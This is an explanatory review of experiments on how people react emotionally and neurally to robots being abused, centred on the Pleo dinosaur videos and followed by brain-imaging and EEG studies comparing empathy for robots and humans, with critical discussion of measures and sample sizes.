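# How people react to watching a robot dinosaur being abused: the Pleo experiments and their follow-ups

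## Why researchers filmed a robot dinosaur being hurt

People report feeling worse after watching a video of someone beating and strangling a toy robot dinosaur than after one of someone petting it, and they are more physiologically aroused while watching the abuse. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany reported this result in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, published online in November 2012 and in print in 2013. They then scanned the brains of 14 people to compare reactions to a robot, a human and a box.

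Both studies belong to human–robot interaction, the field that examines how people perceive and treat robots. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, the lead author, said in an interview for The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?* in April 2013 that she was inspired by the growing use of robots as companions for old people, in Japan for instance. The research also had an ethical motive, because people who have to decide what role robots should play in their lives ought to know what robots make them feel.

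### Pleo

The dinosaur in the videos was Pleo, a toy that Ugobe began shipping in December 2007. Its designer, Caleb Chung, had co-created Furby, a talking toy from the late 1990s. Pleo was shaped like a week-old Camarasaurus, a long-necked plant-eater, partly because a bulky body and a large head leave room for motors and sensors.

Kate Darling, who studies people's feelings about robots, bought a Pleo in 2008. *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021) describes its green rubbery skin, big blinking eyes, craning neck and wagging tail. The toy had a camera in its snout, microphones, infrared detectors and force sensors, so it could react to sound and touch. At the edge of a table, it would lower its head, pull in its tail and back away whimpering. It also had a tilt sensor, and Darling once urged a friend to hold her Pleo up by the tail to see what would happen. The motors whirred,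 the body squirmed, and after a second or two a whimper came from its open mouth, followed by louder cries. A program produced this response by using the sensor's signal to control the motors and speaker, which doesn't require the toy to feel anything. Darling knew exactly what the program would do, but she still asked her friend to put the toy down and then tried to comfort it.

Pleo was not perfectly lifelike. A Fox News reviewer complained of the near-constant whir of its 14 motors, though he soon found himself overlooking it, and he praised how well the sounds matched the movements. Gizmodo's *Ugobe Pleo* puts the price at $349, far less than that of Sony's robot dog Aibo, and credits Pleo's soft skin with encouraging people to touch it in a way that Aibo's hard plastic shell did not. Rosenthal-von der Pütten told The Verge that she chose Pleo because it was relatively inexpensive and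 had lifelike coos and tail wags.

The choice of Pleo affects how far the results generalize. Bob Christopher, who founded Ugobe with Chung, recalled in Robohub's *Building Social Robots* (2014) that the company wanted lifelike movement that would turn customers into "proud pet owners". Pleo was therefore close to a best case for an emotional reaction, so a strong response to it would not show that people feel anything for a robot vacuum cleaner.

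### The media equation

The experiment was based on the media equation, a theory that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. The name is short for "media equal real life", meaning that people respond to computers, television and other media socially, much as they respond to other people. As Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) explain the theory in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, a few cues are enough to trigger this response, such as language, interactivity, or the machine filling a role that a person usually fills. In this account, the cues set off social habits automatically and draw attention to whatever is person-like about the machine and away from the knowledge that it has no feelings. Reeves and Nass argue that human brains evolved without practice in telling real social cues from fake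 ones, because for thousands of years only humans displayed rich social behaviour.

Experiments with ordinary computers gave the media equation some support. People apply gender stereotypes to computers and follow rules of politeness with them, for example by giving a computer kinder feedback when that same computer asks for it. They can do both without believing that the computer has a gender or can take offence. The hypothesis is about what people do and feel in spite of what they know, so the fact that "everyone knows it's only a toy" doesn't refute it.

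The media equation predicts that people will be reluctant to mistreat a robot and will be upset to see one mistreated. Read literally, it implies that they will react as strongly as they would to the mistreatment of a human. A weaker reading implies only the same kind of reaction, perhaps a much fainter one. Most of the evidence from before 2012 bears on the literal reading and counts against it.

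### Electric shocks and a hammer

Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu, at the Eindhoven University of Technology, noted that owners of Aibo, a robot dog, switch it off when it bores them, but nobody would accept similar treatment of a real dog. To find where the illusion that a robot is a social being breaks down, they went to extremes in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008) and borrowed the design of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram had told volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake in a memory task, and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in increasing pain and begged to stop, while an experimenter urged the volunteer to continue.

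Bartneck and Hu put a robot in the learner's place. It sat on a table in front of the participant, connected by cables to a console. The cover story was that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants taught it 20 word combinations and raised the shock by 15 volts after each error. As the voltage rose, the robot's arms shook harder and a synthesized voice said things such as "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". If a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

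All 20 participants in Bartneck and Hu's experiment went to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that they copied, in which the victim was in the same room, 40% of participants did, and the average final shock was about 315 volts. Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) used a virtual character as the learner, and 17 of their 20 participants (85%) went to the maximum.

The gap between 100% and 40% is large, but the comparison is loose. Bartneck and Hu ran no human-victim group of their own, so they compared their Dutch students and university staff with people Milgram had tested decades earlier in another country. Because every participant reached the top of the scale, the experiment also couldn't show how much further people would have gone. It also measured obedience rather than compassion. The participants "showed compassion for the robot", Bartneck and Hu write, but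 the experimenter's urging was always enough to overcome it.

In their second experiment, the researchers asked people to kill a Crawling Microbug, a cheap little robot that crawls towards light. The "smart" version had both light sensors at full sensitivity and found a flashlight beam easily. The "stupid" version had one sensor at its minimum and had trouble reaching the beam. Each of 25 students played with one robot for three minutes. Then a laptop sounded an alarm, the experimenter announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the student got a hammer and instructions to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes. The robot counted as dead when it stopped moving and its lights went out.

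The students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one, a difference just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .045). Apparent intelligence may protect a robot, but the smart robots ended up no less damaged on Bartneck and Hu's five-level scale, and the number of blows did not correlate with the number of pieces. Since each student had to go on until the robot was dead, fewer blows could mean harder blows. Bartneck and Hu raise the possibility of a mercy killing, in which one strong stroke spares the victim. They also concede that a smarter robot may look more expensive, which would make people hesitate whether or not they saw it as "sort of alive".

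The experiment also had practical problems. Midway through, the experimenters noticed that women and men seemed to use the hammer differently, so they added gender to the analysis, which left between five and nine people in each group. They could not run more people because all the robots had been smashed. A camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the sessions, so they could not measure how long people hesitated before the first blow, which would probably have been the most informative measurement. Bartneck and Hu call the results more an indication than solid proof, which seems right.

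An earlier, milder experiment by Bartneck and other colleagues did find hesitation. Horstmann and colleagues report that participants took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during a game. Horstmann's team also doubts whether social norms apply to something as rudimentary as a Microbug, which has no voice and no real face.

So the literal media equation looks wrong for abuse, because people will do things to a robot that many would refuse to do to a person. The weaker version still holds, since students in the hammer study reacted in ways that their obedience did not reveal. They made remarks like "I didn't like to kill the poor boy" and "This is inhumane!", and on the few usable recordings almost all of them giggled or laughed near the end, as some of Milgram's volunteers had.

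### The gap, and a dispute over words

Rosenthal-von der Pütten told The Verge that earlier researchers had not really asked people how they were feeling, or applied objective measures of emotional reactions. Evidence that people grew attached to robots at home was largely anecdotal. Showing people a video was a sensible way to study their reactions, because every viewer sees the same abuse without having to obey orders or handle a hammer, and the experimenters do not need a new robot for each participant. Bartneck and Hu had pointed out that nobody would fund their hammer study with a 200,000-euro humanoid. However, watching harm differs from inflicting it, so a video study cannot overturn what Bartneck and Hu found about behaviour.

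Reports on this research usually describe viewers' reactions as "empathy", a word that covers at least two things. *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (Tolj, Neef and Bruno, 2026) takes its definitions from psychology. Empathy is "feeling as" another, which means having an emotion similar to the one you perceive in them while recognizing that its source is not your own. Sympathy is "feeling for" another, which means feeling sorrow or concern about their state without sharing it. A viewer who feels a flicker of panic as Pleo thrashes in a noose is empathizing, while one who thinks "poor thing" is sympathizing. Viewers may also feel mostly anger at the person holding the rope, which is neither empathy nor sympathy.

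Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, argues that researchers on human–robot interaction often measure sympathy and call it empathy. The clearest example is a 2009 study by Laurel Riek and colleagues, who showed people film clips of robots that differed in how human they looked. They measured empathy with one question after each clip: "How sorry do you feel for the protagonist?" Feeling sorry for someone is sympathy almost by definition. Riek's team also expected people with high scores on the Empathy Quotient, a standard questionnaire, to feel sorrier for the robots, but did not find this. Quick finds that unsurprising because the questionnaire deals largely with reading other people's feelings and handling social situations, which differ from pity. That explanation is plausible, but a single question is a noisy measure and could have missed a real link.

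This is partly a dispute about labels. Some psychologists count sympathy as a component of empathy, and the designers of the Empathy Quotient deliberately included pity and concern. The review *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* uses "empathy" for both sharing experiences and feeling compassion. Quick also says the two overlap, since you cannot feel sorry for a robot's plight without first perceiving it, in some sense, as suffering, even if you don't believe it really suffers. But saying that viewers felt the robot's pain is a stronger claim than saying they pitied it, because it requires evidence that their emotion resembled the one the robot displayed. When Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues write that their participants expressed "empathic concern" for Pleo, they are using a technical term that, despite the adjective, means sympathy.

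### What the measures can show

The two Duisburg-Essen studies relied on self-report, skin conductance and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Self-report, usually a questionnaire, is the only one of the three that can tell pity from anger or disgust, but people may answer as they think a decent person should. *Faces of Emotion*, a later study with Pleo videos, gives this bias as the reason for also coding viewers' facial expressions. Skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes the sweat glands more active, is much harder to fake. It shows how strong a reaction is and when it comes, but excitement raises it as well as distress. A sudden noise can raise it too, which is a problem when the robot shrieks in one video and purrs in the other. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* explains that fMRI tracks blood flow in the brain; more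 exactly, it detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. It can show that a brain region responds more to one video than to another, but not which emotion the person felt, because a region such as the amygdala takes part in many emotional and other processes. Similar activity for a robot and a human therefore does not prove that the two feelings were the same. In a small sample, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none.

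## The video experiment: feelings and bodily arousal

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues gave their two videos of Pleo the same structure. Each had five ten-second scenes separated by two seconds of black screen, about a minute in all, according to *Facing Social Robots* (Menne, 2020), a dissertation that borrowed the format for later experiments. In the friendly video, a hand strokes Pleo's neck and body, and the toy purrs and wags its tail. In the torture video, according to The Verge, the same hand wraps Pleo's head in plastic, beats its body and strangles it with a makeshift noose while the robot flails, roars and writhes. The hand also bangs Pleo's head on a table, a scene Menne had to omit from her own films because one of her robots was too delicate and expensive. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* also mentions crying and choking noises during the abuse,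 and babbling as well as purring during the petting.

The two videos use the same robot and hand and are the same length, so none of these can explain why people react differently to them. But the torture video also has harsher sounds and more violent movements, which may account for part of the difference.

### The design

About 40 people took part (The Verge and Scientific American both report 40), and each watched both videos, making the type of video a within-subject factor. People differ a great deal in how much they sweat and how readily they tick "very strong" on a questionnaire. Comparing each person's reactions to the two videos removes most of that variation.

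The researchers also varied, between subjects, whether people already knew the robot. One group spent ten minutes with Pleo before the videos, while the other had never seen it. They included this factor because of anecdotal evidence that people become attached to robots at home, some of it from elderly people with animal-like robots. If attachment drives the reaction, people who have played with Pleo should mind its mistreatment more than people who haven't.

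The 2×2 design crosses the type of video with whether participants had met Pleo beforehand. It can show whether meeting Pleo changes people's reactions in general and whether it makes the abuse in particular harder to watch. Reactions to the two videos would differ more in the group that had met Pleo if meeting it made the abuse harder to watch.

### The measures

The researchers recorded skin conductance and heart rate during the videos. They measured feelings with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard questionnaire with ten words for pleasant states, such as "enthusiastic", and ten for unpleasant ones, such as "upset". People rate each word from 1 to 5, so each half gives a score between 10 and 50.

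The team wrote its own questionnaires for reactions to the videos and the robot. Menne reused several of them and gives sample items:

- Evaluation of the video: whether it was disturbing or repugnant, for example.
- Evaluation of the robot: whether it seemed unlikable or cold, for example.
- Pity for the robot and anger at the torturer: five statements, including "I felt pity for the robot" and a hope that the treatment would soon stop.
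- Empathy with the robot: seven statements, including one about sympathizing with its situation and one, scored in reverse, that it did not feel anything.
- Feelings attributed to the robot: ten statements about what the viewer could imagine, such as that the robot had fun or was very relaxed.

Some of these scales are less specific than their names suggest. One combines pity and anger into a single score, so a viewer who felt sorry for Pleo could get the same score as one who was only furious with the person holding the noose, but only the first is expressing sympathy. The empathy scale mixes feelings with beliefs, even though someone can be upset by the video while being sure that the robot felt nothing.

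Pity and anger are also hard to compare across the two videos, because it makes little sense to ask people whether they were angry at the torturer when they have just watched someone stroke a toy. A higher score after the torture video is therefore close to guaranteed, so how high the score is matters more than the fact that it rises. When Menne used the scale, answers to its five statements were reasonably consistent after the torture video (a Cronbach's alpha of .77, where 1 would be perfect consistency) but not after the friendly one (.52), so she dropped the scale for the friendly video.

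### What viewers felt

As Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues had predicted, participants showed more arousal during the torture video and had more negative and fewer positive feelings after it. They also expressed empathic concern for the robot. Menne reports that they were more likely to attribute feelings to Pleo after the torture video.

The increase in "physiological arousal" was an increase in skin conductance, meaning that people's hands sweated more. Their heart rate did not change. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the sweat glands respond mainly to the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, while the heart also receives signals from a branch that slows it down. Unpleasant images often slow the heart briefly as people pay attention to them, which can cancel out any speeding up.

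The Verge described the skin-conductance result as stronger signs of distress. The sensor alone can't show distress, but the questionnaires make it a sensible guess. If people sweat more during a video and say afterwards that it made them feel bad, the arousal was probably unpleasant. The link would be firmer if the people who sweated most also felt worst, which can't be determined from group averages.

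On the scale for attributed feelings, a high score means that the viewer imagined positive feelings in the robot, and a low score means negative ones. A lower score after the torture video therefore means that people imagined a less happy Pleo. It doesn't show that they credited it with more feelings overall. People can also imagine that a robot is suffering without believing it, just as they can say what a cartoon character feels without thinking that the drawing has a mind.

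A later experiment by Menne suggests that viewers felt discomfort more than anguish. Her participants averaged about 19 on the 10-to-50 scale of negative feelings after watching the abuse of a Pleo. Her videos and participants were different, so the number doesn't apply exactly to this experiment.

### Ten minutes with Pleo

Reactions did not detectably differ between people who had played with Pleo beforehand and people who had never seen it. According to the paper's abstract, acquaintance "does not play a role", but the experiment was too small to support such a strong conclusion.

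A rough calculation by the present author, not one from the paper, shows why. Suppose that each group had 20 people, and measure the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals vary. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the gap between two group averages, is then

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations.

An observed gap has to reach about 2 standard errors to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To clear that bar 80% of the time, which is the conventional target, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

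2.8 × 0.32 ≈ 0.9 standard deviations.

Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large and 0.5 medium. If ten minutes of play had strengthened people's reactions by 0.5 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have missed it about two times in three. Even if the two groups had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval would have run from roughly −0.64 to +0.64, so a medium effect in either direction would still have been possible. These figures also apply to the test of whether the play widened the gap between reactions to the videos, which also compares one score per person across two groups of 20.

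The comparison between the videos is much more sensitive, because all 40 people watched both and served as their own controls. By a similar calculation, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.45 standard deviations, where the standard deviation now measures how much the change varies from person to person. It is therefore reasonable to trust the difference between the videos while remaining unsure whether acquaintance had an effect.

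Ten minutes is also a short time to get to know Pleo compared with months of having one at home. It could have made some people fonder of the toy and others more aware of its whirring motors, so an average near zero might hide real effects on individuals. The experiment does suggest that people don't need to have met Pleo to mind seeing someone hurt it, since the group that hadn't met it reacted too.

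According to Menne, the researchers also found no effect of gender or personality (measured as loneliness, the tendency to seek out other people's company, and general empathy) on emotional state or arousal. They suspected that their participants were too similar for such differences to show. The sample was also too small to detect weak effects reliably. With 40 people, a correlation between a trait and the reaction would need to be about 0.43 to reach significance 80% of the time, and links between personality and behaviour are often weaker than that.

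### Violence, noise or suffering

The results show that people react differently to the two videos, but not why. Pleo's apparent suffering may have upset them, as the media equation would predict. Or they may dislike watching a person be violent, such as by wrapping something's head in plastic and strangling it, even when the target is a toy. Viewers may also have disliked seeing someone wreck an expensive gadget.

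Pleo's cries might also raise skin conductance by themselves. One way to test this would be to film the same hand strangling a cushion and dub the cries over it. If viewers sweated just as much, the robot would have little to do with the result. A much weaker reaction would be good evidence that viewers of the original video cared about what was happening to Pleo.

The 2013 experiment can't separate these explanations because Pleo was the only victim. A video of an object being treated the same way would have shown how much of the reaction the violence produces by itself, and researchers could have judged the strength of the reaction to the robot by comparing it with the reaction to a human or a live animal. The result is compatible with viewers caring about Pleo almost as much as they would about a puppy, or only a small fraction as much.

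Participants could also have guessed which answers the researchers expected, because they saw a robot petted in one clip and strangled in another and then answered questions about pity. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. They are a particular worry in within-subject designs, where each participant sees every condition and can easily compare them. Skin conductance is less vulnerable to this problem than the questionnaires are.

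The experiment measured people's first reactions to a video. The Verge asked whether they would respond differently with Pleo in front of them, or after living with it for longer.

### Watching the viewers' faces

Isabelle Menne and Frank Schwab, at the University of Würzburg, addressed some of these problems in *Faces of Emotion* (2018). They showed each of 62 people one video, in which Pleo was either treated in a friendly way or tortured. Menne explains that they chose this between-subjects design to reduce demand characteristics and the effect of people's wish to give respectable answers. Someone who sees only one video can less easily guess what difference the researchers expect.

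As in 2013, the abuse left people in a worse mood: those who saw it reported more negative feelings, and fewer positive ones, than those who saw Pleo treated kindly. This supports the earlier finding more strongly than an exact repeat would have, because each person saw only one video, which makes the comparison less sensitive. With 31 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The result suggests that the earlier finding didn't depend on showing everyone both clips. The study doesn't test the arousal result, because it took its objective measure from the face instead of the skin.

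Menne and Schwab analysed viewers' expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced in 1978. It breaks facial movement into "Action Units", the smallest muscle movements that an observer can see. Action Unit 4, for example, is a lowering of the brows, and Action Unit 12 is an upward pull of the lip corners. A trained coder notes which units appear in the recording before anyone interprets them as an emotion. In Menne's later research, coding one minute of video took between 20 and 60 minutes.

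Viewers of the torture video lowered their brows more often than viewers of the friendly one, and showed a wide range of other movements that mostly go with negative emotions. Brow lowering tends to accompany unpleasant feelings, so it can roughly indicate that a reaction is unpleasant while the video is playing, which neither of the 2013 measures could do. In experiments that record electrical activity in the face, the muscle that lowers the brows becomes less active as the material gets more pleasant.

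Brow lowering still doesn't reveal which unpleasant feeling a viewer had, because it is common in both anger and sadness. The questionnaire has the same problem, since it lumps pity together with anger at the torturer. People also knit their brows when concentrating or confused, and some viewers must have been confused about why anyone would want to strangle a toy dinosaur.

Smiles were harder to interpret. The lip-corner movement appeared in both conditions, and Menne and Schwab conclude that it does not necessarily indicate positive emotion. Nervousness is one plausible reason, as with the giggling in Bartneck and Hu's hammer experiment. Participants may also have found a roaring toy dinosaur with a plastic bag over its head a bit funny, even if they found it unpleasant too. An enjoyable smile usually also raises the cheeks and tightens the skin around the eyes, so the mouth alone does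 not reliably show whether someone is smiling from enjoyment.

This study weakens the doubt about guessing more than the other doubts about the 2013 experiment. It doesn't remove that doubt completely, because people can still tell that "I felt fine" is an awkward answer after watching a robot being tortured, and they have some control over their faces. The study also doesn't separate the effect of Pleo's apparent suffering from that of its cries. Menne later tested robots that were switched off as well as on, and found no sign that the abuse raised negative feelings only when the robot could move and make sounds. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reaction, but even a silent Pleo has a face and big eyes. To find out how much of the reaction was to violence itself, researchers needed to show people something other than a robot being abused.

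## The brain scans: robot, human and box compared

Unlike the video experiment, the brain-scanning study compared reactions to Pleo with reactions to a human and a box. Fourteen new participants in an fMRI scanner watched each of the three being treated affectionately in one video and violently in another.

According to Scientific American, the human wore green and the box was green to match Pleo. The Verge reports that the team reused the two Pleo videos and filmed an anonymous woman getting the same treatment, including the plastic bag and the noose. The affectionate scenes were less alike. Smithsonian Magazine mentions petting, tickling and feeding for the robot, and a massage for the human.

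According to the press release *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), the team used a scanner partly because people often struggle to put their feelings about a robot into words, or find it strange to be asked. Participants still filled in questionnaires after the videos, and their answers proved important for interpreting the scans.

### What the scans found

Activity in limbic structures looked similar for the human and the robot. Chin, Haring and Kim (2023), in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, name the amygdala, the insula and the inferior frontal gyrus as the regions with similar patterns. The insula helps people sense the state of their own bodies. The inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers don't usually count as limbic, helps people recognize others' actions and expressions, among many other tasks.

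Watching the woman being abused nevertheless produced a stronger response than watching the robot being abused. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues reported the full results in *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014). Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, summarizing that paper in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* (2019), place the difference in the right putamen, a region best known for helping to control movement but also involved in processing emotion.

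The questionnaire results were consistent with the scans. Participants reported some empathy for the robot and more for the human, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Early summaries of the study disagree about which treatment produced similar brain activity for the robot and the human. *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, a 2013 conference abstract by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, reports that *violence* towards either led to similar activation patterns in "classic limbic structures". The April 2013 press release has almost the same sentence about *affection*. Both report more concern for the human during the abuse. The 2014 paper supports this difference in concern, since the putamen difference comes from comparing the two abuse videos. The press release is therefore the safer short summary, with similar responses to affection and a stronger response to the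 human being abused.

The abstract may still be right, because "similar patterns" and "different activity" can come from different comparisons. Suppose abuse raises activity in some region more than affection does, by 1 unit when the victim is human and by 0.5 when it is a robot. Researchers who compare each abuse video with its friendly counterpart will see the region respond to both victims, and may call the patterns similar even though the responses differ in strength. If they subtract the response to robot abuse from the response to human abuse, they will find a difference.

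Later researchers have sometimes missed this distinction. *Can You Activate Me?*, a 2021 review by Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues, reports that the study found no differences in emotional areas when a human or a robot suffered violence, but the study did find a difference in that comparison.

### The trouble with the box

The box was meant to show how the brain responds to an attack on something nobody could feel sorry for. But according to The Verge's report on Rosenthal-von der Pütten's findings, brain activity did not differ significantly between the experimental and control videos. Taken at face value, this means that people reacted similarly to the torture of a box and of a woman.

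Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the procedure. One participant said she felt sorry for the person attacking the box, whose hand looked as if it hurt from the blows. For future studies, Rosenthal-von der Pütten planned to replace the human torturer with a disembodied hammer. She also stressed that her main interest was the comparison between human and robot, and that she had questionnaires to supplement the scans.

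The hurt hand is also a problem in the robot videos, because a hand beats Pleo too. Some of the response to these videos could be empathy for the person doing the beating. Using a hammer would remove that possibility, but it would also remove most of the cruelty, which may be part of what upsets people.

The box result also exposes a weakness in the argument from similarity. If the lack of a significant difference between human and robot shows that people have similar feelings for both, then by the same reasoning they have similar feelings for Pleo and a box, which few people would accept. It isn't odd that the human differed from the robot while neither differed detectably from the box, since the box may have fallen somewhere in between, or the measurements may have been too noisy to place it.

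### Fourteen people

How large would a difference have to be for this study to find it? Take the simplest case, in which each person watches two videos and the researchers compare the average responses in one brain region. Measured in standard deviations of the individual differences between the two responses, the standard error is

1/√14 ≈ 0.27.

As in the calculation for the video experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

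2.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations.

With so few people, the standard deviation is uncertain, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. The study would miss a medium effect of 0.5 about three times in five.

These figures are optimistic, because a brain scan covers thousands of points and researchers normally set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Cross and colleagues used an initial threshold of p < .001 when searching the whole brain. At that threshold, a study of 14 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 1.3 standard deviations or larger.

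To argue that people respond the same way to the human and the robot, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. A sample of fourteen people is almost never large enough for this. Even if the two average responses were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.58 standard deviations in each direction.

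The small sample is less of a problem for the finding that the abused human produced more brain activity, because the study did detect that difference. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But its direction is believable, mainly because participants also reported stronger reactions to the abused human in the questionnaires.

A larger sample still wouldn't show that limbic activity means empathy. Cross and colleagues discuss this problem for the "pain matrix", a set of regions, including the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, that respond both when people are in pain and when they watch others in pain. Some researchers take activity there as a sign of empathy. Others argue that these regions respond to anything salient, painful or not. Cross and colleagues don't take a side. Videos of a woman with a plastic bag over her head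 and of a thrashing robot dinosaur are both salient, and they could hold people's attention equally but leave them with quite different feelings.

### Does the brain register a robot's pain?

A better test compares a robot in a painful situation with the same robot in a harmless one. Researchers usually study empathy between people this way too. *Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism* explains that the objective measure of empathy for pain is the difference in brain activity between painful and non-painful events. The harmless version controls for what people see and for other processing unrelated to empathy.

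Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) used this design with 15 students in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It locates brain activity poorly but can time it to within milliseconds. The students saw 56 photographs of human and robot hands from a first-person viewpoint, each for half a second. In the painful pictures, a knife or similar object was cutting a finger. For the harmless versions, the researchers moved the blade a short distance away.

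The main results concern the P3, a positive wave that in this study ran from about 350 to 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared. From 500 milliseconds on, painful pictures produced a larger wave than harmless ones for both human and robot hands. Before that, the difference was significant for human hands (p = .018) but not for robot hands (p = .381). Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people empathize with robots much as they do with humans, but that the process starts more weakly, perhaps because a robot's perspective is harder to take.

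The evidence for the weaker start is thin. A significant effect for one hand and a non-significant effect for the other do not show that the two effects differ. The interaction between pain and type of hand, which tests for that difference, missed the usual threshold (p = .079), as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge. The interaction was also non-significant in the later half of the wave (p = .176), so the claim that people respond similarly to both hands there again rests on a failure to find a difference, this time with 15 people.

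There was a clear interaction in a different time window, between 300 and 350 milliseconds (p < .001), when pain reduced the brain response to human hands but not to robot hands. Suzuki and colleagues think a knife cutting into a robot's hand may have looked unnatural. This is the strongest sign in their data that the brain treated the two kinds of injury differently, though the difference may have nothing to do with empathy.

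Still, the late P3 is better evidence of a reaction to robots than anything in the 2014 study, because it differed between injured and uninjured robot hands. It might reflect noticing an injury more than sharing the pain, though. The students occasionally had to judge whether a picture was painful, which gave them a reason to look for blades in fingers, and earlier research had found that this late response shrinks when people aren't paying attention to pain. The result is also hard to extend to a dinosaur, because the robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one.

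### When nothing differs

Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, ran a similar test with faces and a larger group, 39 students at the University of Denver. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to estimate blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. This method is less sensitive to movement than fMRI, but they measured only the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

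The students saw ten human and ten robot faces, all with neutral expressions. For the painful condition, the researchers edited in a syringe needle that pierced the face, leaving a slight dent in human skin and a crack in a robot's surface. The pictures came in ten-second blocks of five, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how much pain each human or robot was feeling.

Students gave higher pain ratings to faces with needles than to faces without (p < .001), and to humans than to robots (p = .002). The needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for humans and robots (p = .997 for the interaction). Students rated human faces as being in more pain than robot faces even when nothing was touching them, so the gap was not specific to the injury.

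The brain measurements showed no significant differences between humans and robots, or between faces with and without needles. Chin and colleagues did not detect a prefrontal response even to human pain, though many earlier studies have found responses to it in various parts of the brain. Without a detectable response to human pain, the lack of a human–robot difference can't show that the brain responds to both kinds of pain in the same way.

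The students' ratings suggest that they noticed the needles, so the measurement probably missed their brains' response. Chin and colleagues point out that the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are central to empathy for pain, lay outside the area they recorded. They add that a needle in an expressionless face is a subtle cue, and that the variety of faces may have blurred the signal. They also had to correct for testing 20 measurement channels, which made small effects harder to find.

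Chin and colleagues compare their result with the 2014 study. In their discussion, they say that study found no difference between human and robot videos, whether affectionate or violent. It did find a difference for violence, as they correctly report in their introduction. Even without that mistake, the comparison would be weak, because two failures to find a difference, each with its own explanation, are not evidence that the responses are the same.

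Their data contain one hint of a shared response. Students who said that other people's distress tends to make them anxious showed more activity for needle pictures, and less for neutral ones, at one channel on the left side. This held across human and robot faces. The result remained significant after the researchers corrected across channels, but it needs repeating because they ran separate analyses for four empathy scales at 20 channels, which gave many possible correlations.

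### Believing that a face is a robot's

Besides differing in whether they can feel, human and robot victims usually have different shapes, surfaces and ways of moving, any of which can alter brain activity. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Do we empathize humanoid robots and humans in the same way?*, avoided much of this problem by studying humanoid robots that look the same as people. Participants saw faces with pained or neutral expressions and believed they were either patients or robots. The researchers recorded both EEG and fMRI.

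People said they understood and shared the robots' pain less than the patients'. Brain responses to pained and neutral faces also differed less for robots, both late in the EEG response and in the left temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that is active when people think about what others believe or feel. Wu and colleagues also found evidence that a robot identity inhibited the influence of part of the right prefrontal cortex on this region, while a patient identity did the opposite.

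This is the most persuasive evidence that the brain responds less to a robot's pain than to a human's, because the difference is hard to explain by the robot looking like a machine. It also fits the 2014 finding for abuse, although the brain regions differ. For the media equation, it suggests that knowing what something is changes how people react to it, even when the social cues are about as strong as they can be. But the response was reduced rather than absent, so the result doesn't rule out the weaker version of the hypothesis.

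### A week with Cozmo

If the gap exists because people have spent their lives among humans and hardly any time with robots, getting to know a robot should narrow it. Cross and colleagues tested this with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a forklift-like arm and a screen that displays its eyes. They scanned 26 young adults, sent each of them home with a Cozmo for five days, asked them to interact with it for at least half an hour a day, and then scanned them again.

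In the scanner, participants watched ten-second videos of Cozmo and a female actor who seemed to receive painful or pleasant electric shocks to the head through a pair of wires. The shocks were fake. In the pain videos, the actor winced and clenched her teeth, while Cozmo rolled quickly backwards, tilted its eyes down and raised its arms.

The researchers then used repetition suppression, which relies on the fact that brain regions tend to respond less to something they have just responded to. Seeing the actor in pain should dampen the response to Cozmo in pain straight afterwards if the same nerve cells handle both, but not if separate cells do. This tests for a shared mechanism more directly than checking whether the same large region is active in both cases, because a region can contain many groups of cells that do different things.

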